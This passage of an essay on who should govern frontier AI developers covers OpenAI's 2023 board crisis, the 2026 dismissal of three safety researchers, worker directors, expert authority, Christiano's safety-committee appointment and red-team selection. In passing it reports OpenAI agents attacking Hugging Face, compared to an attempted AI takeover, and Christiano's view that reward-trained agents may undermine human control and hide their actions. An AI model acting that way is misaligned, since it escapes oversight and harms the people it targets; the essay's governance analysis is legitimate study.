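The best reply, from Anthropic's 2023 announcement, is that if investors choose the directors and can sue or dismiss them, every legal pressure on a director favours the investors' financial interests. In the $20 billion example, investor-appointed directors would be doing their job by releasing the model. Giving investors the last word would prevent a damaging fight between guardians and owners only because the owners would always get their way.

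Fried and Reiter count investors' losses as a harm, which seems right for Ben & Jerry's. It is less clearly right for a developer that holds back a dangerous model, because the guardians are there to provide caution, and caution means giving up some profit. Anthropic also told investors before they invested that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term. Those investors can hardly object in principle to such a decision, though they can still object to a bad one.

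The claim that overreach hurts the mission is harder to dismiss, but it rests on two cases. In both, the guardians lost because other people controlled something the guardians needed. Unilever could transfer the sales rights, and OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave. Letting investors remove the guardians would have weakened them further. A better lesson might be that guardians need the support of the people who have to carry out a decision, or at least need to know in advance that they don't have it.

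Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's in one respect, the supermajority provision, which they call a "kill switch" that protects investors from an overreaching trust. They concede that it may also weaken the trustees on safety. They wrote before the share sale. If thezvi has read the prospectus correctly, the founders and employees now control the provision, and outside investors can't count on it for protection.

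## Whether staff accept the people who decide

OpenAI's directors were entitled to dismiss their chief executive in November 2023, but three of the four who did so lost their own seats within a week because staff would not accept the dismissal. Proper appointment was evidently not enough, and directors and executives may also need the consent of their staff. Staff consent when they are willing to be led by these people, which they can show by voting or by continuing to work.

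Staff who withhold consent may be rejecting the decision, the procedure, or the person who decided. Suppose an executive pauses a training run. An engineer who thinks this is a mistake rejects the decision and wants the pause lifted. If she complains that nobody explained the decision or asked her team, she rejects the procedure, and an explanation and a chance to respond might satisfy her even if the pause stays. If she thinks the executive is incompetent or serves the wrong interests, she rejects the person, and may want somebody else in the job even if she agrees with this pause.

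Staff's demands are therefore better evidence of what they reject than the strength of their protest. A resignation could express any of these objections. A petition with specific demands is more informative, though people who sign it endorse every demand, including ones they hardly care about. Silence is the least informative, since people who need their jobs may keep quiet whatever they think.

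### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sitting directors chose new members, so staff had elected none of the six. Toner joined in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky gave up a seat that had come with a $30 million grant from his foundation, Open Philanthropy.

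Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and those who remained had not agreed on replacements. The vacancies made it easier to dismiss Altman, because four votes were enough for a majority on a board of six but would not have been on a board of nine.

On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. Executives pressed them for details over the weekend and got very little. By Monday the directors had appointed their second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had by then offered Altman a job and assured the staff that it had jobs for them too.

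More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter to the directors that week, including Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier. The letter included all three kinds of objection. The signatories wanted Altman and Brockman back, complained that the board had produced no written evidence for its allegations, and called the directors unfit to oversee OpenAI. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board that summer. The staff were trying to influence who would govern them as well as what those people would decide.

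Altman was chief executive again within five days. Taylor became chair of a new board with D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

The crisis is evidence of whether staff accept the directors' power over the person who makes safety decisions. Predicting from it how staff would react if directors blocked a release requires a further inference, because dismissing a chief executive is not itself a safety decision.

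### What the review and later testimony added

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. The firm concluded that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to remove him. It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

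These findings support the staff's complaint about procedure much better than their complaint about competence. But the summary deserves some caution, because the people who hired the reviewers got their seats as a result of the revolt, and outsiders can't check the summary against the evidence.

Toner said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety was involved after all, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what they hear about it. The directors had told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them, which is a good explanation for not consulting staff but a poor one for telling them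 so little afterwards.

In October 2025, Sutskever said in a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He thought the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced. He had not expected the staff to cheer the removal, but he had not expected them to feel strongly about it either.

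His testimony is the clearest evidence that selection affected the decision. The same complaints about the chief executive led to no action while he had enough friends on the board. The testimony is much weaker evidence on whether selection affected how the staff reacted.

### Why the staff revolted

The staff's later behaviour casts doubt on the assertion in their letter that they mainly distrusted the directors. They had demanded that every director resign, but they went back to work even though D'Angelo stayed. They also accepted Summers, whom they hadn't proposed. If their main objection had been to the directors, they would probably have held out longer over who replaced them.

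The lack of reasons explains more of the revolt. When Shear took the job, he wrote that the directors had handled the dismissal very badly, and he promised an independent investigation of the process. Staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they could not assess. Yet better reasons might not have been enough. Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than anyone and still signed the letter, saying that he wanted to reunite the company. When Toner made her accusations public, staff did not revolt against Altman in a comparable way. This is weak evidence, because some of the most likely sceptics had left by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led work on controlling much more capable AI, left almost exactly six months after the crisis, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI*.

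Staff showed their loyalty to Altman by filling social media with hearts, and Weber might have recognised the charismatic authority of a founder. But Toner said that employees had heard they must choose between Altman's return and the company's destruction, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. That December, Business Insider reported that some had felt pressure to sign the letter. A missing name stands out once most colleagues have signed, so the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of loyalty than the first.

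Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation at the start of the year. The crisis put the sale in doubt, which gave employees a financial reason to threaten to leave but not to follow through, since anyone who went to Microsoft might have lost the shares altogether.

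The sale and the fear of collapse probably explain why nearly all staff signed, since they gave even people with no strong view of Altman or the directors a reason to. Because the directors stayed silent, staff had nothing to weigh against those reasons. This explanation rests on the order of events and the incentives, as nobody seems to have surveyed staff privately at the time. If it is right, the crisis is weaker evidence about how selection affects staff's acceptance of a board than it first appears. A board elected by staff might have provoked much the same reaction if it had endangered the sale without explanation.

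The settlement made things worse for some employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he had worried about OpenAI's culture even before the crisis, and pointed to the removal of three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI. In May 2024, weeks after breaking up its long-term safety team, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman would lead it himself. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

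### Three dismissals in October 2026

Three members of OpenAI's safety staff appealed to that committee two years later, after the company dismissed them. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies to preserve monitorability, people's ability to follow an AI system's reasoning by reading the intermediate steps it writes out. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that the company had allowed to investigate an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, she coined the word "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up.

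Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest chronology. Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs whose reasoning humans cannot read. Balesni shared it with colleagues and wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a director and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets first.

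On 1 September, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more capable but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and found that some of the Signal chats with him had disappearing messages turned on. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

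In accounts collected in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the three say they were given different reasons and nothing in writing. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although communicating with METR was his job. Balesni was told he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets. Wang was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for recruiting, the IT department never removed it when she asked, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

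OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a statement of 9 October that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said there had been a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings, and that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email as such.

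That last remark is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says the company gave her, unless it objected to what she did with the access. An employer may have good legal reasons for keeping the details private, and an investigation may find things that the people under investigation leave out. But OpenAI's denial doesn't help an outsider decide whether it retaliated against its critics, because a company that hadn't would deny it and, as Understanding AI points out, one that had would also have strong reasons to.

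As the old board did in 2023, OpenAI justified a dismissal by a loss of trust and gave almost no details, but this time no mass revolt followed. A lack of detail alone is therefore not enough to make staff rebel. Unlike the 2023 dismissal, losing three researchers did not threaten the company's survival or anyone's share sale, and the people who stayed had just seen colleagues lose their jobs. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. If he is right, the lack of a revolt does not show that staff accepted the dismissals.

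### An appeal to the safety committee

On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's directors, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, keep its models monitorable, and support open discussion between its researchers and the wider field. They also wanted OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (as quoted by thezvi).

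In these recommendations, they do not ask for their jobs back or for anyone's removal. They object mainly to procedure, and the letter's tone is fairly restrained given that a security guard had recently escorted them out. They were harsher elsewhere. Wang wrote that colleagues who raised concerns "could be next, without being told why", and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

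The three researchers may have accepted the committee as a legitimate authority even though they no longer trusted the managers. This reading has some support. Kolter does not sit on the company's own board, and the committee's power to require changes to safety procedures could plausibly extend to rules on contact with outside assessors. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* also reports the researchers' claim that they had gone through official channels before their dismissal, coordinating their outside contacts with directors and senior executives.

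But they wrote to four bodies, and the Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own leaders. If they had particular faith in the committee, they would have had less reason to write to the others. They also posted the letter on X, where current staff, journalists and legislators would see it. A public appeal can be a way to test a body or make its silence embarrassing. The appeal shows that the three thought the committee ought to answer for how OpenAI treats safety staff, but it is weak evidence that they expected it to do so.

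They also appealed when they had little left to lose at OpenAI. A current employee with more to lose might not appeal. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom the company dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak, says he got an official warning for sending directors a memo about weak security against espionage. He disputes the leak allegation. If his account is accurate, staff can have good reason not to contact a board even when it has a formal right to hear from them.

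Research leaders replied publicly, but the committee does not seem to have done so. The day before the letter appeared, a research leader had said in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. In mid-November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, which partly fulfilled the first recommendation. Wang doubted that this kind of access would be enough. She worried in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was happening.

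Twenty House Democrats also wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and sent the company 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November, including what the three researchers had shared and why it justified dismissal. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

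Their letter also cited New York Times reporting that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to ship the models on time. The employees were heard but overruled, and it is not on record whether they then objected only to the decision or also to the people who made it.

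### Two open letters and a resignation

Some staff have rejected the idea that companies should choose their own overseers. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn" (breakdown from Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Most of their demands were procedural: an end to agreements that stop people criticising a company over risks, an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and an independent body, and protection for those who go public when other channels fail.

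The letter's signatories also wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are not enough to change this, in a sentence quoted in NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Replacing one director with another would not meet that objection. OpenAI's directors evidently reassured an investor even though they left some of the staff unconvinced. A month after the letter, Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on the board, saying it was satisfied with how the company had rebuilt it.

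Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. The criticism is fair, though the confidentiality agreements they were protesting may partly explain the lack of detail.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, objected to the many decisions that together set the speed of AI development. Its signatories wanted the US government to help slow the most advanced work. Wang, who signed it, put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they were 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers. They did not call for anyone's dismissal, but people who trusted their own executives to slow down would have had less need of the government's help. However, even an executive who wants to slow down may be unable to do so alone while rivals continue.

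The letter shows that serious disagreement extends well beyond a handful of people who have left, but not how common it is. The signatories were not a random sample, and the 90% of staff who did not sign do not necessarily accept the present pace. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may never have seen the letter.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is harder to classify. Hindustan Times reports that when he left, he warned publicly that some of the people who build AI see a real possibility that it will kill everyone. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him, but a rival's agents carried out that attack, so he seems to have objected more to the industry's decision to continue than to Anthropic's directors or how they were selected. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, which makes it more likely that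 he was sincere, though not that he was right.

After Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing. Employees with no formal vote had helped to change at least what the decision-makers said in public.

### Should staff help to choose?

One argument for giving staff a formal part in choosing decision-makers is that they build and test the models, so they often see a danger before the directors do. They also know which colleagues are careful and which only sound careful. Another argument is that staff have to carry out the decisions. A pause has no effect if engineers quietly keep training, and a board that dismisses a chief executive needs staff who are willing to work for the next one.

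OpenAI's old board might have benefited from a director elected by the staff. Sutskever worked among the staff every day and still misjudged how they would react. An elected director might have warned the other directors, or told them which reasons the staff would need to hear. Experiments modestly support this argument. The Ugandan farmers responded more to a monitor they had elected than to one chosen by chance, but the American students who voted against a fine were at first no more cooperative when their group had adopted the fine by vote.

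The main objection is that staff have interests of their own. In the earlier example, a release adds $20 billion to a developer's value but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out $1 trillion of it. If the company is worth $1 trillion, an employee with $5 million in shares expects to gain $100,000 from the release and lose $50,000. Her shares therefore give her a reason to vote for directors who would approve it, even though people outside the company expect to lose far more than the company gains. Salaries and careers also give staff reasons to favor the release. The 2023 share sale suggests how strong such interests can be when they align.

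Staff also don't represent the people at risk. A model could help someone attack a hospital's network, but the hospital has no vote at the company that built the model. Managers choose the staff, so they can hire enthusiasts and dismiss critics. The people most worried about safety may also resign, as Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo did. An election held after such departures would measure only the consent of those who remained.

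Even a fair election might not produce a cautious director. If staff filled three seats by proportional voting, a group would need just over a quarter of the votes to be certain of winning one. Wang estimates that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" would fall well short of that, unless many colleagues who hadn't signed agreed with them.

These objections apply more strongly to letting staff choose every decision-maker than to giving them a smaller role. Staff could elect one director among several, or confirm a safety executive nominated by the board. Either arrangement would draw on their knowledge without letting shareholding employees control the outcome. Neither would help the hospital, which needs its own representative.

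### Worker directors in Germany

Germany has long required many companies to let workers elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. A simple comparison of companies with and without worker directors would prove little, because companies with better managers might also have better relations with their workers. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) instead uses a change in the law. Smaller stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to keep giving workers a third of the seats, while those founded later did not. Companies founded shortly before and after the change should otherwise be much alike.

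Jäger and colleagues found that worker directors did not raise pay relative to what similar workers earned elsewhere and had no clear effect on profitability. Companies with worker directors built up more capital, such as buildings and machines, and outsourced less. Economists had often predicted instead that worker directors would use their power to push up wages and that owners would respond by investing less.

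This weakens the fear that employees would use board seats mainly to enrich themselves, but it gives little reason to expect that they would slow an AI developer down. If worker directors make companies invest more, staff-elected directors at OpenAI might favour another data centre over a longer test. The German workers held only a third of the seats, so they could not have passed anything on their own, and most did not own large stakes in their employers.

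The study also doesn't measure acceptance. *Voice at Work*, a paper by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer on a similar right in Finland, comes slightly closer because it measures whether workers quit. Representation had no effect on how many quit voluntarily and improved job quality slightly at most. If a seat on the board made staff much more willing to accept decisions they disliked, one might expect fewer to quit. But most people don't quit over a decision they dislike, so the paper could easily have missed a moderate change in acceptance.

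### Employee votes at Anthropic

Anthropic gives its staff a limited formal vote. Their class of stock does not give them their own director, but if thezvi's reading of the prospectus is right, staff and founders voting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The founders would then need the staff's support to weaken the trustees, and employees who valued the trust could refuse it. This is a check on the founders that outside investors lack. But the objection about employees' financial interests is strongest here, because the trustees hold no shares and a proposal to overrule them would most likely come up when their caution was costing everyone else money. Anthropic could reduce this conflict by letting staff vote on who becomes a trustee but giving them no part in overruling the trust. Staff would still have a stake in the share price, but they would be choosing a trustee for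 a one-year term without knowing which release that person might oppose.

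## Choosing decision-makers and red teams for technical expertise

A director elected by the staff can still misread a report on what a model can do. Developers therefore often justify their choice of a director or tester by technical expertise, the ability to judge technical matters correctly more often than most people. OpenAI (2024) gave this reason when it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general with cybersecurity experience, to its board and its safety committee. Two months later, it announced that Zico Kolter would bring expertise in AI safety to both.

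The argument behind such appointments has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a model is safe enough depends on technical facts.
2. Experts judge those facts better than other people do.
3. Outsiders can tell who the experts are.
4. People should accept a decision from whoever is best able to judge.
5. Staff and outsiders should therefore accept the safety decisions that experts take.

People defer to experts this way every day, as when airline passengers let the pilot decide whether to land in fog. They may be less willing to defer to experts on AI. In the Facebook experiment, people rated expert panels above juries of ordinary users, but in the Swedish experiments it rarely mattered whether experts or elected politicians had made the decision.

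### The size of a risk and the choice to run it

The first premise is only half true, because a safety decision requires both a factual judgment about how likely the model is to cause harm and a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable for the sake of the benefits. Knowing how a model works gives nobody special insight into the value judgment.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He described these as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. Two directors could both accept the 4% estimate and still vote differently on a release, and no further test would settle their disagreement. One might think that no product justifies such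 a risk, while the other might give more weight to patients who would benefit from faster medical research.

The two questions are also hard to separate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. When OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra before it was sure that the model had reached the Critical level, it risked a false alarm to avoid missing a danger. That was a sensible choice, but it depended on a judgement about which mistake would be worse, not only on the test results.

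A developer could have experts estimate the risk and somebody else set the limit on acceptable risk. This would stop testers from quietly choosing the limit themselves. It works less well if the experts' estimates differ widely, because whoever picks the experts then strongly influences the result.

### Who judges better, and how outsiders can tell

Experts judge some technical questions more reliably than others. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people acquire reliable judgement where events follow regular patterns and feedback comes quickly. Someone who attacks models for a living has both, since an attack succeeds or fails within minutes. A director judging the chance that AI escapes human control has no such patterns or feedback to learn from.

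Informed people's forecasts can differ widely on the second kind of question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, estimated 0.38%. Nobody can check those forecasts yet, but the experts were less wrong on one nearer-term question. They gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with 2.3% from the superforecasters, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. This modestly supports the second premise, though the evidence comes from forecasting rather than safety decisions.

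The third premise is hard for outsiders to satisfy. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five clues a layperson can use: how well the rival experts argue, how many other experts agree, what their credentials are, what interests they have, and how often they have been right. AI safety has no professional licence, and very few people in the field have a long track record. Agreement is also a weaker clue than it seems because, as Goldman pointed out, ten people who all follow one teacher add little to what the teacher said.

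Nakasone's appointment shows that recognised expertise may not win acceptance. He had run the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, and few people could have known more about cyberattacks. Edward Snowden, who leaked the agency's secrets in 2013, responded by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products, and called the appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*). He objected to whom Nakasone's skills would serve, so more qualifications would hardly have answered him. Snowden has a history with the agency, however, and we can't infer from his reaction what most users thought.

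People also disagree about which expertise matters. David Robinson worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years before leaving in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his view that OpenAI mostly fixes problems after they appear, and that the industry should bring in safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. Those fields have learned from many disasters how to build systems that survive a single failure or mistake. An aviation engineer may know little about how a model reasons, but the attack on Hugging Face also involved a badly secured test environment, which she might have spotted faster than a machine learning specialist.

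### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even if everybody agreed who the experts were, their expertise would not give them a right to decide. He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to assume that someone who is right about what a group ought to do therefore has authority over it. A doctor, for example, may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no authority to order him to eat it.

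Estlund, writing about governments, grants that some decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognizing them. But he argues that authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree with any list of who is wise. He adds that a group picked for its education may share biases that outweigh its knowledge, even if nobody can yet identify those biases.

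The objection is weaker inside a company. An engineer has agreed to follow her employer's instructions, so an expert executive's authority over her comes from his position, and his expertise was only a good reason to appoint him. People outside the company have made no such agreement, so they can accept that a committee of researchers knows more than they do and still claim a say in decisions about the risk.

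Estlund's own theory allows for authority without consent in emergencies. After a plane crash, a flight attendant may tell an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but it would be wrong of him to refuse, and Estlund thinks a wrongful refusal doesn't release him from the duty. An engineer who sees AI agents breaking out of a test could claim similar authority to shut them down. A planned release is seldom so urgent, so there is usually time to ask who should decide.

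Expertise is therefore a much better basis for the right to advise or publish a judgement than for the right to decide. An expert who decides needs another basis for that right, such as a proper appointment or a mandate from the people at risk.

### Paul Christiano joins the safety committee

On 9 September 2026, six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the company's board as well, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there.

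Few people have stronger technical credentials for the post than Christiano. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which made ChatGPT possible. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he still leads, and was one of Anthropic's first trustees. From 2024 to 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026).

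The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". His own statement bears this out. Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He gave two reasons:

- AI may soon automate AI research. Better models would then do better research, and this feedback could be strong enough to produce more algorithmic progress in six months than in almost a decade before.
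- Developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this is more than a theoretical possibility.

He also wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". In effect he was asking people not to apply the argument from expertise to him. By that standard, his presence on the committee is no reason to accept a release they can't check.

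The appointment is still some evidence that OpenAI wants real scrutiny, because a company looking for easy approval would have little reason to choose someone with these views. But he has only one vote on the committee, and he now has to review the decisions of a fellow director, Sam Altman. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that same autumn, but no public record connects him to the decision.

### Recusals

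Christiano kept a part-time government role as a senior technical adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the agency whose safety work he used to lead. The agency tests advanced models, including OpenAI's. According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself at the agency from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

The second recusal protects OpenAI's rivals, since an OpenAI director would otherwise see tests of their unreleased models. It also means the agency has to evaluate models without him, which was a large part of his work there. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* predicted that the recusal would do little to calm wider worries about the industry's influence on policy. Recusal can't remove all influence, because he may still advise the agency on general questions that affect OpenAI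 along with everyone else.

### Supporters and critics

People who share Christiano's concerns reacted most sharply. In the comments on his LessWrong forum post, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one critic wrote that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic himself, to act with too little integrity. He thought AI companies had captured the field of AI safety, and that by joining the board Christiano was committing himself not to speak honestly about them. The critic had resigned from Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers, because he considered Christiano the main influence on its strategy.

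Another commenter asked about a non-disparagement agreement that Christiano had presumably signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the company's standard agreement and had never said so publicly. He said he held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and holds none now. The commenter found his explanation reasonable, but it was fair to ask about his silence. A critic on a board is valuable partly because he might resign and say why, and outsiders could only guess whether Christiano had been free to do that.

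Christiano's defenders thought it sensible for some careful people to work inside powerful institutions, even if they lose some of their public voice, while others stay fully independent. One defender objected to OpenAI's technical work in general but found this role defensible, and trusted Christiano to leave and explain why if he changed his mind.

The critics predicted that the post would quieten him, but so far it has not. In November he gave three public lectures in which he said that AI developers should probably slow down now. According to Christiano and Wiblin, he compared the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents to an attempted takeover by AI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He spoke for himself in the lectures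 and the interview, so they are evidence that he is willing to criticise the industry in public, but not of what he does in the committee.

The publicity also shows how hard an expert's numbers can be to use. Christiano has put the risk of losing control within a year at 4%, all things considered. He has also given a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI able to overthrow a government will exist within a year, whether or not it tries to. And he has given roughly even odds of an AI takeover if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. These estimates are compatible, but a reader who sees them in separate headlines could easily conclude that he keeps changing his mind.

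### How developers choose red teams

Developers appoint the leaders of their red teams much as they appoint other managers. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a head of preparedness, the post responsible for catastrophic risks, at a salary of $555,000 plus shares. Management can also reassign these leaders, as OpenAI did in July 2024 when it moved an earlier head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to other research. OpenAI says the research leads who cover catastrophic risks now report to its head of safety. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, led by Logan Graham, was part of the policy division in 2025, which separated it somewhat from the people who build the models.

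A technically excellent red-team lead may still hesitate to report a problem that would delay a release if the executive who wants the release controls her career. Professional standards for internal auditors address a similar conflict by having the board approve the appointment and removal of the chief auditor. A developer could give its safety committee the same power over the red-team lead. Managers could still look for the best candidate, but they would need the committee's approval to remove a lead who reports too many problems.

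OpenAI has been more open about how it chooses outside testers. When it invited applications to its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it listed these criteria:

- expertise or experience in a relevant field
- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- diverse backgrounds, including groups that have had little part in such work
- a spread of countries
- fluency in more than one language
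- technical ability, which was not required

For its red team, OpenAI sought expertise well beyond AI, in fields ranging from chemistry and cybersecurity to law, linguistics and child safety. It set the selection criteria and decided who met them. It would call on different members for different models, pay them, and often require them to keep their work confidential.

In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), Lama Ahmad and colleagues at the company describe its process. OpenAI first works out which threats a model might pose and which of them to test. It then picks testers with relevant expertise, decides which versions of the model they can use, and gives them instructions and a way to record what they find. Finally, it turns some of the findings into automated tests that it can repeat on later models. The method is sensible, but a danger that OpenAI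 misses in the first step may have no expert looking for it. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. The pool of qualified testers for the most serious risks will therefore probably shrink.

To assess whether GPT-5 would help someone plan a violent attack, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security. Unlike most machine-learning researchers, such people know what a real attack plan looks like. OpenAI described the exercise in the GPT-5 system card, the safety report it published with the model in August 2025.

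A red team's membership matters most when the team finds no working attacks. The model may be safe, or the team may have lacked the right skills, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing who was on the team. When a team does find an attack that works, others can repeat it, so they don't need to trust the person who found it.

### When different people judge the same answers

More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. OpenAI wrote in the system card that many of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and what they probed. It also thought that how it recruited them favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worry about. In its list of credits, OpenAI added that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. Christiano later said something similar about joining the board.

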